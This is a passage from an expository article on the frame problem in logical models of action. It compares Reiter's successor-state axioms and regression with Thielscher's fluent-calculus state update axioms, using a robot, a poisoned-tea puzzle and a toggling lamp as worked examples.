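# The frame problem in logical models of agents: successor-state axioms and state update axioms

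## What the frame problem is and how logic describes actions

The frame problem is a difficulty in describing actions in formal logic. A description has to cover both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged, because a logical system supports only conclusions that follow from its axioms. Most actions leave almost everything unchanged, so the second part can grow far longer than the first. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the problem in 1969 while working with the situation calculus, a way of writing about actions in first-order logic that McCarthy had devised earlier in the decade.

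Two solutions within classical logic are closely related. Ray Reiter's 1991 version of the situation calculus has one axiom for each fact that can change. The fluent calculus, as presented in Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999), has one or a few axioms for each action.

### A robot and one door

A robot stands in a corridor outside an office whose door is closed. The robot has two actions: Push, which opens the door, and Walk, which takes it from the corridor into the office. The facts that these actions can change are At(Corridor), At(Office) and Open(Door). Facts that actions can change are called fluents.

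A situation is a history of actions. S0 is the history in which nothing has happened yet, and Do(a, s) is the history s with the action a added at the end. After the robot pushes the door, the situation is Do(Push, S0). If it then walks, the situation is Do(Walk, Do(Push, S0)). The situation calculus ties a fluent to a point in the story by giving it a situation as its last argument, so the starting facts look like this, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

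At(Corridor, S0) ∧ ¬At(Office, S0) ∧ ¬Open(Door, S0)

A state is the collection of fluents that are true in a situation. Different situations can share a state. If the robot pushes the door twice, the second push makes the history longer but leaves the same fluents true. Reiter uses "situation" to mean a history, but McCarthy and Hayes used it to mean the complete state of the universe at an instant.

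Effect axioms describe what actions do. The robot needs three, each of which holds for every situation s:

(1) Open(Door, Do(Push, s))

(2) At(Corridor, s) ∧ Open(Door, s) → At(Office, Do(Walk, s))

(3) At(Corridor, s) ∧ Open(Door, s) → ¬At(Corridor, Do(Walk, s))

Axiom (1) has no condition, so the door is open after any push. Axioms (2) and (3) apply only if the robot is in the corridor and the door is open. Many domains also have precondition axioms, which specify when an action is possible. Here the robot can always try to walk, but a closed door stops it.

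The obvious plan for reaching the office is to push and then walk. Let S1 be the situation after the push and S2 the situation after the walk. Deriving At(Office, S2) from axiom (2) requires both Open(Door, S1) and At(Corridor, S1). Open(Door, S1) follows from axiom (1), but At(Corridor, S1) cannot be derived. Although the robot was in the corridor in S0, no axiom connects that position with its position in S1.

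This is a gap in the axioms, not a fault of the proof method. A conclusion follows in classical logic only if it is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true. In one interpretation, the robot is in the corridor in S0 and nowhere in any later situation, and the door is open exactly when the last action was a push. The starting facts and axiom (1) are true in this interpretation. Axioms (2) and (3) are also true, because the robot is never in the corridor while the door is open. But At(Corridor, S1) is false, so it does not follow from the starting facts and the three effect axioms, which allow the robot to vanish when it opens a door.

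### Counting the missing axioms

The direct repair is to add frame axioms, which are formulas stating that an action leaves a fluent unchanged:

(4) At(x, s) → At(x, Do(Push, s))

(5) ¬At(x, s) → ¬At(x, Do(Push, s))

With axiom (4), the plan can be shown to work. Axiom (5) is also necessary, because without it the robot could be in both the office and the corridor after a push. Stating that walking does not affect the door takes two more axioms, one for an open door and one for a closed door. Further axioms must cover the case where the robot walks into a closed door and stays where it was.

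Each pair of an action and a fluent needs about two frame axioms, one for when the fluent is true and one for when it is false. With A actions and F fluents, Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case at about 2 · A · F. For 100 actions and 100 fluents, that is about 20,000 axioms. If each action changed three fluents, 300 effect axioms would describe all the changes. McCarthy and Hayes counted one condition for each pair, which gives mn conditions for n actions and m fluents, half of Soutchanski's figure.

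Besides being numerous, frame axioms are easy to miss, and a single omission can block a proof, as the missing axiom (4) did. Adding an action means going through all the fluents again. Frame axioms can also be false. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, gives the example of a robot that can walk and drop an object at the same time, so an object it held at the start of a walk may no longer be in its grip at the end.

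### Writing the axioms down and reasoning with them

Thielscher separates two aspects of the frame problem. The representational frame problem is the effort of writing down what actions do not change, and the inferential frame problem is the effort of computing it.

Solving the representational problem does not necessarily solve the inferential one. Suppose a fact is true in S0 and a proof needs it twenty actions later. With frame axioms, the reasoner must carry the fact through every situation in between, with a separate inference for each action. If the proof needs fifty such facts, that makes 1,000 inferences just to show that these facts did not change. Replacing the frame axioms with a shorter set of formulas saves writing, but each fact may still need its own inference at each step. Thielscher makes this complaint about Reiter's axioms. The number of inferences depends on the task,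 since a proof that uses one old fact carries only that fact, while a full description of the new state has to include all of them.

Most symbolic AI programs avoid the extra work by using what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the parts of their stored description that an action affects and leave the rest unchanged.

The logical frame problem is how to state and derive the non-effects of actions concisely, given the fluents, the actions and their effects. The wider problem that philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor took up is how an agent with an open-ended stock of beliefs could work out which of them an action bears on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the logical problem is "more-or-less solved", while the philosophical one remains a threat for those who think the mind computes over sentence-like representations.

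### From the telephone to the fluent calculus

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem when they tried to formalize a plan to make a telephone call by looking up the number and then dialing it. As Schubert recounts, their axioms could not show that the plan would work even if the caller had a telephone and a directory and the other person was at home, because nothing in the axioms ruled out the telephone disappearing when the caller looked up the number. They extended the axiom for looking up a number by adding that the caller keeps all possessions and the other person stays put. They disliked this repair because it was ad hoc and every further action would require more such additions.

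STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, took the updating of facts out of logic altogether. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, were reacting to a system by Cordell Green that found plans by proving theorems. Green's system needed a special axiom to the effect that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and it might have to use that axiom again after every move. In STRIPS each action has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. For the robot at the door, Walk would look like this:

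- Precondition: At(Corridor) and Open(Door)
- Delete: At(Corridor)
- Add: At(Office)

The program removes the deleted facts from its description of the world, puts in the added ones and keeps everything else, so an action that doesn't affect the open door need not mention it. The program uses a theorem prover only within a single description, to check whether an action is applicable or the goal holds.

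The method works best when the description is a complete list of the facts, and Thielscher counts STRIPS among the approaches restricted to that case. The original design, however, allowed arbitrary first-order formulas in the description. To keep it consistent, Nilsson and Fikes had the program delete every clause that contained an atom on the delete list, and they accepted that it would sometimes delete too much. Suppose the description consists of "the door is open" and "the door is closed or the window is open", which together imply that the window is open. If the robot now closes the door, the program deletes both clauses because both mention the door. The description then no longer implies that the window is open, although nobody touched it. Lin and Reiter observed in *How to Progress a Database II* that it had never been clear what these operations meant in logical terms when the description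 was incomplete.

Researchers who stayed within logic first tried to add a general assumption that as little as possible changes. That required non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can overturn an old conclusion, and the results were often wrong. Andrew Haas proposed a different kind of axiom in 1987, and Schubert developed it under the name explanation closure. Such an axiom lists the actions that could explain a given change. For the robot's departure from the corridor there is only one:

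(6) At(Corridor, s) ∧ ¬At(Corridor, Do(a, s)) → a = Walk

If the robot were no longer in the corridor after the push, then by (6) Push would have to be the same action as Walk. A further axiom states that actions with different names are different, so the robot is still in the corridor. If a designer later gives the robot actions for painting walls or ringing bells, (6) covers them without any addition.

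Schubert argued that few closure axioms are needed because only a few actions change any given fluent, whereas a given action leaves a great many fluents unchanged. The total size of the closure axioms should therefore be of the same order as that of the effect axioms. He offered this as an intuitive and empirical claim about how people naturally describe such domains, and doubted that anyone could make it fully precise.

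He also showed that a closure axiom can contain information that the effect axioms lack. Suppose a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether a certain cup is fragile. The closure axiom "whatever breaks was dropped" leaves open whether the cup would break if dropped. Minimising change would wrongly imply that the cup survives. However, the closure axiom does not follow from the effect axiom, so someone has to know that it is true.

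Reiter (1991) combined the effect axioms and closure axioms for each fluent into a single formula, the successor-state axiom, which gives the fluent's value after any action in terms of the situation before it. Soutchanski counts one successor-state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, so the domain with 100 of each needs 200 axioms, compared with about 20,000 explicit frame axioms. This count leaves out the axioms that keep action names distinct, which grow with the square of the number of actions and come to roughly 5,000 here, though they all follow one pattern. The title of Reiter's paper describes the solution as simple "sometimes", and it covers deterministic actions that happen one at a time, have no duration and have no hidden indirect effects.

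The fluent calculus began separately, with work by Steffen Hölldobler and Josef Schneeberger in 1990. For years researchers saw it mainly as a relative of certain non-classical logics in which facts are resources that actions use up and produce. The fluent calculus stays within classical logic, but nobody had established how its expressive power compared with that of the situation calculus. Thielscher took up that question by rebuilding Reiter's axioms step by step. His main tool was reification, treating facts as terms of the logic so that variables can range over them and functions can apply to them. He reified whole states as well as single fluents. This led to the state update axiom, which gives the entire next state as the old state with some fluents removed and others added. He proved that state update axioms are essentially equivalent to Reiter's axioms, provided that the effects of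 each action can be listed in advance.

### Answering questions about the future

Projection is the task of deciding whether a statement holds after a given sequence of actions. Regression does this by working back from the last action, rewriting the statement one action at a time until it concerns only the initial situation. Progression instead updates the description of the world after each action, then checks the statement against the final description.

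Once the non-effects are stated, either regression or progression can determine whether the robot is in the office after Push and Walk. Regression works backward from the end. The robot is in the office after walking if it was already there, or if it was in the corridor and the door was open. After the push, the door is open and the robot has not moved, so the robot ends up in the office if it was in the corridor or the office in S0. It was in the corridor, so the answer is yes. Progression works forward from the initial state, in which only At(Corridor) is true. It adds Open(Door) after the push and replaces At(Corridor) with At(Office) after the walk.

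Either method is straightforward when knowledge is complete, because anything missing from the list of facts is false, so every condition is either true or false. In *Exploiting a Relational DBMS for Reasoning about Actions*, De Giacomo and Palatta treat the initial facts in this case as an ordinary relational database and actions as operations that change it.

Progression is harder when the agent has only partial knowledge. Suppose it knows only that the robot starts in the corridor or the office. The answer to the regressed question is still yes, but progression now has to carry an "or" forward, which a plain list of true facts cannot express. One solution is to update every state that is still possible, which is how *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) defines progression under uncertainty. However, the number of possible states can double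 with every fluent whose value is unknown, so ten light bulbs that may each be on or off give 1,024 states. The agent may also not know which object a fact is about. In one of Soutchanski's examples, it knows that some block is on block D but not which one.

Actions can also make unknown facts depend on each other. Suppose the robot is in the corridor, does not know whether the door is open, and walks without pushing first. Afterwards, either the door is open and the robot is in the office, or the door is closed and the robot is still in the corridor. The robot's position and the state of the door are both uncertain, but observing the door would reveal both. A description that records each fluent separately as true, false or unknown loses this dependency.

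## The poisoned tea with one axiom per fluent: successor-state axioms and regression

Thielscher compares the two calculi on a murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into a cup of tea and offers the tea to his aunt. She drinks it and dies, and a later diagnosis finds that poison killed her. According to a reliable witness, the nephew had no opportunity to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison was in the milk.

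People draw this conclusion without noticing its assumptions: mixing milk into tea does not kill anyone in the room, harmless tea does not kill the person who drinks it, and harmless milk does not make harmless tea poisonous. Each describes something that an action leaves unchanged, and the conclusion does not follow unless the axioms supply them all.

### What the effect axioms leave open

The puzzle needs two fluents and two actions. Poisoned(x, s) means that x is poisoned in situation s, and Alive(x, s) means that x is alive in s. In the action Mix(p, x, y), person p mixes x into y. In Drink(p, x), person p drinks x. Each action has one effect axiom:

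(7) Poisoned(x, s) → Poisoned(y, Do(Mix(p, x, y), s))

(8) Alive(p, s) ∧ Poisoned(x, s) → ¬Alive(p, Do(Drink(p, x), s))

At the start the tea is not poisoned and both people are alive:

¬Poisoned(Tea, S0) ∧ Alive(Nephew, S0) ∧ Alive(Aunt, S0)

Nothing here settles whether the milk is poisoned. For the tea puzzle, S1 is the situation after the mixing and S2 the situation after the aunt drinks:

S1 = Do(Mix(Nephew, Milk, Tea), S0)

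S2 = Do(Drink(Aunt, Tea), S1)

Suppose the milk was poisoned. By axiom (7), the tea is then poisoned in S1, but it still does not follow that the aunt is dead in S2. Axiom (8) applies only to someone who is alive when drinking, and no axiom lets us infer that Alive(Aunt) holds in S1 from the fact that it holds in S0, just as none established the robot's position after the push.

With a frame axiom saying that mixing kills nobody, the death would follow from the poisoned milk. But the detective has to reason from the death back to the milk, and this frame axiom is not enough for that. Axiom (8) describes one way a drink can kill but does not rule out others, so the aunt might still have died from drinking unpoisoned tea.

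### Building one axiom for each fluent

Reiter's construction starts by collecting, for each fluent, the conditions under which an action makes it true. For Poisoned there is only axiom (7). It names a particular action inside the situation term, so the next step is to replace that action with a variable a and to move the description of the action into the condition. With ∃ for "there is", the result is:

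∃p ∃y [a = Mix(p, y, x) ∧ Poisoned(y, s)] → Poisoned(x, Do(a, s))

In words, x is poisoned after any action in which someone mixes something poisoned into it. The condition on the left is usually called γ+, and the matching condition for a fluent becoming false is γ−. Nothing in the story removes poison, so γ− for Poisoned is a contradiction.

For Alive it is the other way round. No action brings anyone to life, so γ+ never holds, and γ− comes from axiom (8):

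∃y [a = Drink(x, y) ∧ Poisoned(y, s)]

Thielscher also keeps the condition that x is alive before drinking, but it makes no difference to the finished axiom.

When several actions affect a fluent in the same direction, the axiom joins their conditions with "or". Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, give an example with three effect axioms for the fluent Broken. An object breaks if a robot drops it and it is fragile, or if a bomb explodes next to it. It stops being broken if a robot repairs it. So γ+ has two alternatives, dropping and exploding, and γ− has one, repairing.

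So far these are only the effect axioms in another form. The new content comes from Reiter's completeness assumption, which is that γ+ and γ− cover all the conditions under which an action can change the fluent. If a fluent goes from false to true, γ+ must have held, and if it goes from true to false, γ− must have held. Written as formulas, these are the explanation closure axioms that Haas and Schubert had proposed. For Alive, the closure axiom is:

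Alive(x, s) ∧ ¬Alive(x, Do(a, s)) → ∃y [a = Drink(x, y) ∧ Poisoned(y, s)]

The effect axioms and the closure axioms for a fluent F combine into one successor-state axiom, with ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "if and only if":

(9) F(x, Do(a, s)) ↔ γ+(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ−(x, a, s)]

A fluent is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false.

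We can check the two directions of (9) separately. If F is true after an action, then γ− did not hold, because the effect axiom would have made F false. If F was also true before the action, the part in square brackets holds. If F was false before, the action made it true, so γ+ held by the completeness assumption. For the other direction, γ+ makes F true by the effect axiom, and if F was true and γ− did not hold, F stays true by the completeness assumption.

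Soutchanski adds the consistency condition that γ+ and γ− never both hold for the same fluent, action and situation, because the effect axioms would otherwise make the fluent both true and false. The tea puzzle meets this condition because each of its fluents can change in only one direction.

The successor-state axioms for the puzzle are:

(10) Poisoned(x, Do(a, s)) ↔ Poisoned(x, s) ∨ ∃p ∃y [a = Mix(p, y, x) ∧ Poisoned(y, s)]

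(11) Alive(x, Do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y [a = Drink(x, y) ∧ Poisoned(y, s)]

They also need unique names axioms for actions. Mixing is never the same action as drinking, so Mix(p, x, y) ≠ Drink(q, z) for all values of the variables. Two actions of the same kind are identical only if all their arguments are, so Drink(Aunt, Tea) = Drink(Aunt, y) implies that y is the tea.

It now follows that mixing kills nobody. Put Mix(p, y, z) in place of a in axiom (11). The part in square brackets then requires a mixing action to be identical with a drinking action, which the unique names axioms exclude. What remains is:

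Alive(x, Do(Mix(p, y, z), s)) ↔ Alive(x, s)

This covers both frame axioms for the pair, since a person who was alive or dead before the action remains so after it. The proof needs the unique names axioms, because without them "Mix" and "Drink" could name the same deadly action.

### From the death back to the milk

Regression answers a question about S2 by replacing each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom until only S0 remains. To find out when the aunt is alive in S2, put Drink(Aunt, Tea) for a and S1 for s in axiom (11):

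Alive(Aunt, S2) ↔ Alive(Aunt, S1) ∧ ¬∃y [Drink(Aunt, Tea) = Drink(Aunt, y) ∧ Poisoned(y, S1)]

By unique names, the only y that fits is the tea:

Alive(Aunt, S2) ↔ Alive(Aunt, S1) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Tea, S1)

This has removed the drinking, and both fluents on the right now have to go back through the mixing. Mixing does not affect who is alive, so Alive(Aunt, S1) becomes Alive(Aunt, S0). By axiom (10), the tea is poisoned in S1 if the milk was poisoned in S0 or the tea already was. The complete result is:

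(12) Alive(Aunt, S2) ↔ Alive(Aunt, S0) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Milk, S0) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Tea, S0)

The aunt was alive in S0 and the tea was not poisoned. With these facts, (12) reduces to:

Alive(Aunt, S2) ↔ ¬Poisoned(Milk, S0)

The aunt is alive at the end if and only if the milk was harmless. She is dead, so the milk was poisoned. Because every step is an equivalence, the same calculation that predicts the effect of poisoned milk also lets us infer a fact about the beginning from an observation at the end. Thielscher reaches the same conclusion by updating states.

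### What the verdict depends on

The proof depends on the completeness assumption, which Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak (2003), in *Regression in Modal Logic*, divide into two parts. The first is that the list of actions that can ever cause a change is complete, which is why mixing cannot kill in the puzzle. The second is that the list of conditions under which each of those actions causes the change is complete, which is why drinking harmless tea cannot kill.

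If the aunt could also have died from eating a poisoned biscuit, axiom (11) would be wrong. The axiom for Alive would need a second alternative to cover the new action Eat.

A complete list of causes does not guarantee a complete history. Suppose the nephew also mixed sugar into the tea before the aunt drank it, and nothing else is known about the sugar. The successor-state axioms stay the same, but the situation is now a history of three actions. If the sugar, the tea and the milk are distinct substances, regression gives:

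Alive(Aunt) at the end ↔ Alive(Aunt, S0) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Sugar, S0) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Milk, S0) ∧ ¬Poisoned(Tea, S0)

The death then proves only that the milk or the sugar was poisoned. A witness who had the right axioms but overlooked the sugar would still blame the milk without sufficient evidence.

General laws about the domain can also undermine the assumption. Bacchus and colleagues give the example "if one block is on another, the second is not on the first". Such a constraint can imply effects that are missing from the effect axioms, as when putting block A on block B also implies that B is not on A. They therefore assume that the domain has no such constraints, though Lin and Reiter had shown how to compile some of them into the successor-state axioms.

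### The regression theorem

The procedure that solved the puzzle works for a large class of questions. Soutchanski defines it case by case:

- A fluent in S0, or a fact that does not depend on the situation, stays as it is.
- A fluent in Do(a, s) is replaced by the right-hand side of its successor-state axiom for that action, and the procedure continues with the result.
- A claim that an action is possible is replaced by the condition in that action's precondition axiom, and the procedure again continues.
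- For "not", "and" and "there is", the procedure works on the parts and puts the results back together.

Each replacement removes one action from a situation term, so the procedure ends after finitely many steps. It renames variables where necessary so that no quantifier captures a variable from outside its scope.

The theorem applies to what Reiter called a basic action theory, which contains the initial facts, the successor-state axioms, the precondition axioms, the unique names axioms and a set of foundational axioms about situations. The foundational axioms arrange situations in a tree that starts from S0, in which different histories never merge. One of these axioms is an induction axiom, which limits situations to those reachable from S0 by finitely many actions. It goes beyond first-order logic because it quantifies over properties of situations.

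Write D for the whole theory, D0 for the initial facts, Duna for the unique names axioms and R[W] for the result of regressing a statement W. The regression theorem is:

D entails W if and only if D0 and Duna together entail R[W].

The successor-state axioms are used only to produce R[W]. After that, neither they nor the induction axiom is needed, and the remaining question is a first-order one about S0. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which extends regression to statements about what an agent is obliged to do, still describes regression as the most crucial theorem-proving tool of the situation calculus.

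The theorem requires every situation in W to be reached from S0 by a definite list of actions. W may not quantify over situations or include claims that two situations are equal or that one comes before another. *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (2024) uses a stricter version in which the actions also may not contain variables. "Is the aunt alive after the mixing and the drinking?" meets these conditions. "Is there any sequence of actions after which the nephew is dead?" and "Will poisoned tea stay poisoned forever?" do not, because both quantify over situations.

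Within these conditions, both the question and the initial facts can be quite complex. In Soutchanski's example of a student database, Bill's grade in course C100 changes to 60, Sue registers for C200 and Bill drops C100. The question is whether some student is now enrolled in C200, is not enrolled in C100 and has a grade of at least 50 in C200. Regression turns this into the question of whether, in the original records, some student is Sue or was already enrolled in C200, is Bill or was not enrolled in C100, and already had a grade of at least 50 in C200. The change to Bill's grade in C100 drops out because it doesn't affect the answer. The initial records may be incomplete. In this example, they include the fact that Sue is enrolled in C100 or C200, but not which.

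Even after regression, a computer may be unable to settle the question that remains. Belle (2020) notes in *Logic, Probability and Action* that deciding what follows from an arbitrary set of first-order initial facts is undecidable, whether one uses regression or progression. The problem becomes decidable if there are finitely many objects and the initial information is complete, and the 2024 work on time shows that it remains decidable when the theory also contains clocks. If the fluents have no objects as arguments, Demolombe and colleagues can check the regressed formula in ordinary propositional logic.

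### Preconditions and the second sip

The theorem also covers questions about whether an action is possible. Thielscher leaves preconditions out of the puzzle, but suppose that a person can drink only while alive. The axiom would be:

Poss(Drink(p, x), s) ↔ Alive(p, s)

In Thielscher's story the aunt takes "a drink or two". A second drink in S2 is possible only if Alive(Aunt, S2) is true, which by the calculation above requires the milk to be harmless. A second drink would therefore prove the nephew innocent. This follows because poison acts at once in these axioms, where actions have no duration and their effects have no delay. To allow for a slow poison, the axioms would have to represent the time between drinking and dying.

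In Reiter's 1991 version, the successor-state axiom applies only to possible actions, and Bacchus and colleagues use the same form. Reiter dropped that restriction in his 2001 book. Demolombe and colleagues point out that the later axioms give fluents a value even after an action that could not have taken place, so users must check separately that each action was possible. Regression can also do this check. In the student database, the sequence "register Bill for C100, drop C100, drop C100" fails because the precondition of the last step, that Bill is enrolled, regresses to a contradiction.

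### Why the axioms cannot introduce a contradiction

Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that a basic action theory is satisfiable if and only if its initial facts and unique names axioms are satisfiable. A set of axioms is satisfiable if some interpretation makes them all true. Adding successor-state axioms, precondition axioms and foundational axioms to a consistent description of S0 therefore never creates a contradiction. Hofmann (2023) notes in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* that if a fluent has a value other than true or false, such as a robot's position, its successor-state axiom must also give it exactly one value in each situation.

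Once the fluents have values in S0, each successor-state axiom determines the value of its fluent after every possible first action, then after every second action, and so on through the tree. Because each fluent has only one such axiom, no two of them can give it conflicting values. Separately written effect and frame axioms can contradict each other. For example, a frame axiom stating that people always survive a drink would contradict axiom (8) as soon as someone drank poison.

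However, satisfiable axioms can still be incorrect. If a designer wrote conditions γ+ and γ− that could both hold at once, the successor-state axiom would still be satisfiable, because (9) would make the fluent true. This would hide the conflict between the original effect axioms, so the designer has to check Soutchanski's consistency condition before combining them.

### The cost of going back to the start

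In the tea puzzle, regression had to carry Alive(Aunt) back through the mixing, even though mixing doesn't affect who is alive. If the nephew does a hundred other things between the mixing and the drinking, such as drawing the curtains and winding the clock, regression takes 200 more replacements just to carry Alive(Aunt) and Poisoned(Tea) back unchanged. This is the inferential frame problem that Thielscher finds in Reiter's axioms.

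A new question starts again from the end. To find out whether the nephew is alive in S2, regression goes back through the drinking and the mixing a second time:

Alive(Nephew, S2) ↔ Alive(Nephew, S0) ∧ ¬[Aunt = Nephew ∧ Poisoned(Tea, S1)]

The odd condition Aunt = Nephew appears because the unique names axioms for actions do not determine whether "Aunt" and "Nephew" name the same person. Soutchanski includes axioms that do among the initial facts. Given Aunt ≠ Nephew, the formula reduces to Alive(Nephew, S0). Without that axiom, Poisoned(Tea, S1) has to be regressed again, although it was already regressed for the earlier question.

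Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, consider regression less suited to practical use because one progression per action serves all later questions. If an agent has performed 1,000 actions and asks 50 questions, each about a single fluent, regressing every question to the start takes at least 50,000 replacements. Progression takes 1,000 updates, after which the agent can answer all 50 questions from the current description. Hofmann also considers regression over thousands of actions often infeasible.

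The comparison also depends on how much computation an update takes. In *Transforming Situation Calculus Action Theories for Optimised Reasoning*, Ewin, Pearce and Vassos (2014) observe that updating a theory typically takes much more computation than answering a question about the future. An agent that asks few questions may therefore do better to keep its history for a while and regress. They propose shortening that history by swapping neighbouring actions when their order does not matter and removing actions whose effects a later action overrides.

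Whether the order of two actions matters can depend on the facts. If the aunt drinks before the nephew adds poisoned milk, she survives, so in general drinking and mixing cannot be swapped. But if both the milk and the tea are known to be harmless, the same fluents hold after either order. Ewin and colleagues call such actions "just-in-time swappable", and distinguish them from actions that can always be swapped, such as mixing the tea and drawing the curtains.

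### A lamp that doubles the formula

Besides taking many steps, regression can produce very long formulas. Consider a lamp with the fluents On(s) and Connected(s) and a single action, Toggle. Toggling switches the lamp from off to on or from on to off, but only if the lamp is connected. The successor-state axiom is:

(13) On(Do(a, s)) ↔ [a = Toggle ∧ Connected(s) ∧ ¬On(s)] ∨ [On(s) ∧ ¬(a = Toggle ∧ Connected(s))]

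No action connects or disconnects the lamp, so Connected keeps its value. When the action is Toggle, (13) simplifies to:

(14) On(Do(Toggle, s)) ↔ [Connected(s) ∧ ¬On(s)] ∨ [On(s) ∧ ¬Connected(s)]

The right-hand side has four atoms, meaning single fluents without "and", "or" or "not". Two of them are On(s). After another toggle, regression has to replace both, and each replacement brings in two more copies. If A(n) is the number of atoms after regressing On through n toggles, then A(0) = 1 and:

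A(n) = 2 · A(n − 1) + 2

The two copies of On contribute 2 · A(n − 1) atoms, and the two copies of Connected, which regresses to itself, contribute one atom each. So A(n) = 2 · A(n − 1) + 2, and with A(0) = 1 the solution is A(n) = 3 · 2ⁿ − 2.

| Toggles | Atoms when written out | Atoms with shared subformulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 10 | 3,070 | 40 |
| 20 | 3,145,726 | 80 |

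The formula grows because the action's effect depends on a condition. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues regress a switch that every toggle flips, whatever the circumstances. Regressing "the switch is up" through one toggle gives "the switch was not up before", and regressing it through two gives "the switch was up at the start", each with a single atom. Hofmann, following Reiter, states a more general result: regression adds at most linear complexity to the question when the actions' effects do not depend on the situation, as when picking up an object always puts it in the robot's grip and putting it down always removes it. In the worst case, as Belle notes, the regressed formula is exponentially long in the number of actions.

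Even the tea domain can produce this kind of growth. Suppose the nephew alternately pours milk into the tea and tea into the milk. Each time, the liquid that receives the other is poisoned if either was, so its formula is as long as the two previous formulas together. The lengths are 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 atoms after ten pourings. Yet all these formulas mean that the milk or the tea was poisoned at the start.

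The lamp's formula is just as redundant. Two toggles leave the lamp as it was, whether or not it is connected, so the 3,070 atoms for ten toggles are equivalent to the single atom On(S0). A program that simplified the formula after every second step would keep it to at most ten atoms. But finding such simplifications is itself a reasoning problem, and other domains may not have any.

Sharing avoids the growth without having to find them. Instead of copying a subformula wherever it occurs, the program gives it a name and refers to that name. Let C stand for Connected(S0), L0 for On(S0), and Lk for the lamp being on after k toggles. Each toggle then adds one definition:

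Lk ↔ [C ∧ ¬Lk−1] ∨ [Lk−1 ∧ ¬C]

Ten toggles need ten definitions, each with four atoms on the right-hand side, for 40 atoms in all. If the program is given whether the lamp was on and connected at the start, it computes L1 through L10 in order, evaluating each definition once. If it is given neither fact, it can check all four combinations in 40 evaluations, and L10 equals L0 in every one. In domains with many unknown facts, checking every combination would again take exponential time, even though the shared formula stays short.

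These definitions are instances of the successor-state axiom, one for each situation in the history. Sharing keeps them as separate formulas instead of substituting each into the next, which avoids the doubling. The program still needs a definition for every relevant fluent at every step, even at steps that leave it unchanged.

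## The poisoned tea with one axiom per action: state update axioms

A state update axiom covers a single action and gives the whole state that follows, so it doesn't need a separate definition for each fluent at every step. Thielscher derives these axioms from Reiter's in three steps.

### Facts as terms

In Reiter's axioms, Poisoned is a predicate and Poisoned(Milk, S0) is a statement. First-order variables can stand for objects such as the milk, but not for statements. An axiom therefore cannot begin "for every fluent", so each fluent needs its own axiom.

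Reification removes this restriction. Poisoned becomes a function, so Poisoned(Milk) is a term that names a fact, much as "the mother of Ann" names a person. A new predicate, Holds, connects the fact with a situation. The statement Poisoned(Milk, S0) becomes Holds(Poisoned(Milk), S0), and a variable f can replace Poisoned(Milk).

Thielscher proves that a formula of the original language is true in an interpretation if and only if its translation is true in the corresponding interpretation. The new language can also express statements that the original could not, such as ∃f Holds(f, S0), which means that at least one fluent is true at the start.

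### One axiom for each action

Hesham Khalil used reified fluents in a 1996 diploma thesis at Darmstadt to write one successor-state axiom per action. For an action A, let δ+(f, s) be the condition under which A makes the fluent f true in s, and δ−(f, s) the condition under which A makes it false. The axiom is:

(15) Holds(f, Do(A, s)) ↔ δ+(f, s) ∨ [Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬δ−(f, s)]

This has the same shape as Reiter's axiom (9), but there the fluent was fixed and the action was a variable. Here the action is fixed and the fluent is a variable. The axioms for the two actions in the puzzle are:

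(16) Holds(f, Do(Mix(p, x, y), s)) ↔ Holds(f, s) ∨ [Holds(Poisoned(x), s) ∧ f = Poisoned(y)]

(17) Holds(f, Do(Drink(p, x), s)) ↔ Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬[f = Alive(p) ∧ Holds(Poisoned(x), s)]

After someone mixes x into y, everything that was true before is still true, and y is poisoned if x was. After p drinks x, everything that was true before is still true, except that p is dead if x was poisoned.

The axioms still depend on unique names, but now for fluents. To show that mixing does not kill the aunt, we substitute Alive(Aunt) for f in (16). The part in square brackets is then true only if Alive(Aunt) is the same fluent as Poisoned(y), which the unique names axioms rule out. The earlier proof compared two actions, Mix and Drink, at this step.

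The advantage of the new form appears when the initial facts are completely known. A complete list has to settle whether the milk is poisoned, and Thielscher assumes that it is:

(18) Holds(f, S0) ↔ f = Alive(Nephew) ∨ f = Alive(Aunt) ∨ f = Poisoned(Milk)

Because of the "if and only if", every fluent missing from the right-hand side is false in S0, including Poisoned(Tea). Now apply (16) to the nephew, the milk and the tea, with S0 for s, and replace Holds(f, S0) with the list in (18). Since the milk is poisoned, the result simplifies to:

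Holds(f, S1) ↔ f = Poisoned(Tea) ∨ f = Alive(Nephew) ∨ f = Alive(Aunt) ∨ f = Poisoned(Milk)

A single application of a single axiom has produced a complete description of S1. Doing the same with (17) gives S2:

Holds(f, S2) ↔ f = Poisoned(Tea) ∨ f = Alive(Nephew) ∨ f = Poisoned(Milk)

The aunt has dropped off the list. The nephew is still on it, although no step of the proof was about him.

### When the starting list has gaps

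This calculation predicts the murder from the poisoned milk, but the detective doesn't know about the milk. The evidence supports only two weaker statements about S0:

f = Alive(Nephew) ∨ f = Alive(Aunt) → Holds(f, S0)

¬Holds(Poisoned(Tea), S0)

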